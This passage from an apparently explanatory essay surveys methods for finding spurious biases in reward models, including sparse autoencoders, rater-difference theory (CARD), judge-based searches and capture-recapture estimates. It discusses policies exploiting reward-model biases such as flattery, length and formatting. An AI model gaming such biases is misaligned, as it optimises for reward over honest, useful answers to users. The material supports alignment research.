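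The need for executable code also limits the search. In the section on precise instructions, none of 95 proposed patterns passed the statistical tests. Ravuru and Srivastava can't tell whether the data had no surface patterns or had some that their code couldn't express. They say the method can't detect biases of topic or style that no simple rule captures.

### Reading features from inside the network

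Sparse autoencoders offer another set of features for describing biases, taken from the network's activations instead of proposed by a language model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) collects the texts that activate each feature and has GPT-4o describe what they have in common. It then sorts the features by whether they correlate positively or negatively with human preferences. One feature responds to structured analytical content such as calculations, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), also uses sparse autoencoders, but to describe the preference data.

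A feature may represent something that no developer would think to measure, though someone still has to interpret it. Sorting features by human preference also puts biases that people share, such as a liking for flattery, in the same positive group as accuracy. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tried to find undesirable features this way before turning to their search. They report that the early results were less fruitful.

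### Using differences among raters

Ng and colleagues ask when quality can be recovered without a list of biases. They describe each answer by a set of hidden factors, some of them spurious, and model each rater's reward as a weighted sum of some of these factors plus noise. If raters differ enough, the factors they all use can be separated from the rest.

Suppose one rater responds to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and flattery. The shared factors are accuracy and clarity, so the method would keep these two and discard length and flattery without anyone having named them. This requires two assumptions about the raters:

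- every rater responds to every factor that belongs to quality
- no spurious factor influences every rater.

If both raters liked lists as well as clarity, lists would also count as quality. If a third rater didn't care about clarity, clarity would no longer count. Adding raters therefore makes it harder to satisfy the first assumption, that every rater values each component of quality, but easier to satisfy the second, that at least one rater is indifferent to each bias. The theory also requires a record of which rater gave each reward, and sufficient variation in the factors and the raters' weights.

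Ng and colleagues say that both assumptions are necessary and that a spurious factor used by everyone would look exactly like a real one. Their theorem therefore doesn't help with the shared biases described in the first section.

The experiments leave this part of the theory untested because they cover only the simpler case in which the developer names the spurious attribute and records it for each example. The method, called CARD, trains a network to compress each text into two groups of variables, only one of which may depend on the attribute. A reward model then uses the other group. On artificial data with known factors, the recovered variables and the true ones predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

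The tests on text resemble those of the causal penalties described earlier. In one, the phrase "Yes, you are right." usually appeared in the better answer during training, and less reliably in the tests. In the other, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The table shows the lowest accuracy in any version of each test:

| Reward model | Added phrase | Colour and size |
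|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Causal penalty | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD did best, but 60% is still poor for telling positive from negative reviews. Much of the gain doesn't seem to come from separating the two groups of variables. A reward model that used both groups reached 55% on the shoe reviews, compared with 31% for the ordinary model. Dropping the spurious group added only 5 points, though it also reduced a measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15. All of these models used the small language model BERT, so the results may not carry over to modern reward models.

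Even in this simpler case, the theory defines quality factors as those independent of the named attribute, so CARD can overcorrect in the same way as regression and the causal penalties.

### What automated searches can miss

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy expect the choice of judge to matter little, as long as the judge is capable and broadly shares human values. That is reasonable for triple spacing, which almost anyone would dislike, but less convincing for flattery, which the commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges favored far more often than people did. With such a judge, the search would discard flattery as a candidate because both the reward model and the judge favor it.

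Judges and reward models may also share biases because both start from pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading open reward models and found that the values each model favours depend on the language model it started from. A developer should therefore choose a judge from a different family than the reward model, and preferably use several judges. This helps only with biases the families don't share.

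A search can also miss an attribute because it is rare before training. Suppose an attribute appears in one answer in 10,000 and adds 1 to the reward. A sample of 1,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of containing it. But in the exact solution to KL-penalised training with β = 0.1, the attribute's odds rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, so it appears in 69% of answers. Real training may never produce the attribute often enough to reinforce it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy give the same caveat about their own findings, since a policy is unlikely to produce triple spacing by chance. They argue for recording such biases anyway, because it is hard to predict which ones a policy will discover.

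Finally, someone has to decide whether a discovered attribute is spurious. The 17 candidates for the Skywork model include suggesting that a conspiracy believer see a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress, and adding a short checklist for reporting unethical behaviour to the police. Some readers would find either one helpful. He and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to group and filter their candidate biases, and one of the six was adding precise uncertainty. In their example, the answer invents a confidence level, which is bad. But a reward model trained to reject all statements of precise uncertainty would also penalise honest ones, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models already penalise uncertainty.

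### Whether repeated searches would be enough

Supporters of explicit correction can reasonably reply that developers don't need a complete list of biases before they start. Developers can search for biases, correct the ones they find, train a policy and search again, leaving fewer biases after each round. Automated searches are also likely to become cheaper and better as language models improve.

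The later rounds could be more productive than the first. A bias that matters will become common in the optimised policy's answers, and the planted-bias experiment suggests that searches work best when a feature appears in a fair share of the sample. A developer could mix answers from before and after training, then look for features that became more common and that a judge dislikes. This would focus the search on biases that optimisation exploits.

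In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use a reward model as its own adversary to expose its failures, and report that fixing them improves robustness without anyone specifying attributes in advance. However, individual failures don't readily reveal the general pattern behind them, so a developer may find it harder to check whether that pattern is a fault.

The judge limits how many biases repeated rounds can remove. Suppose a reward model has 20 biases, the judge shares 4 of them and so cannot recognise them, and each round finds and removes half of the biases that the judge can recognise. The number left falls from 20 to 12, then 8, 6 and 5, but never below 4. Progress may also be less steady, because correcting one bias can redirect optimisation to another, as Lamparth and colleagues warn.

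Developers can estimate how many recognisable biases remain by running two separate searches. If one finds 10 biases, the other finds 8, and 4 appear in both, a standard method from wildlife surveys estimates a total of 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The two searches have found 14 of these, so about 6 remain. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same obvious biases, and it leaves out any that the searches' judges would not recognise. To find those, developers need evidence that doesn't depend on the judges' preferences, such as checking factual claims or asking experts to use the model freely and report anything that seems wrong.
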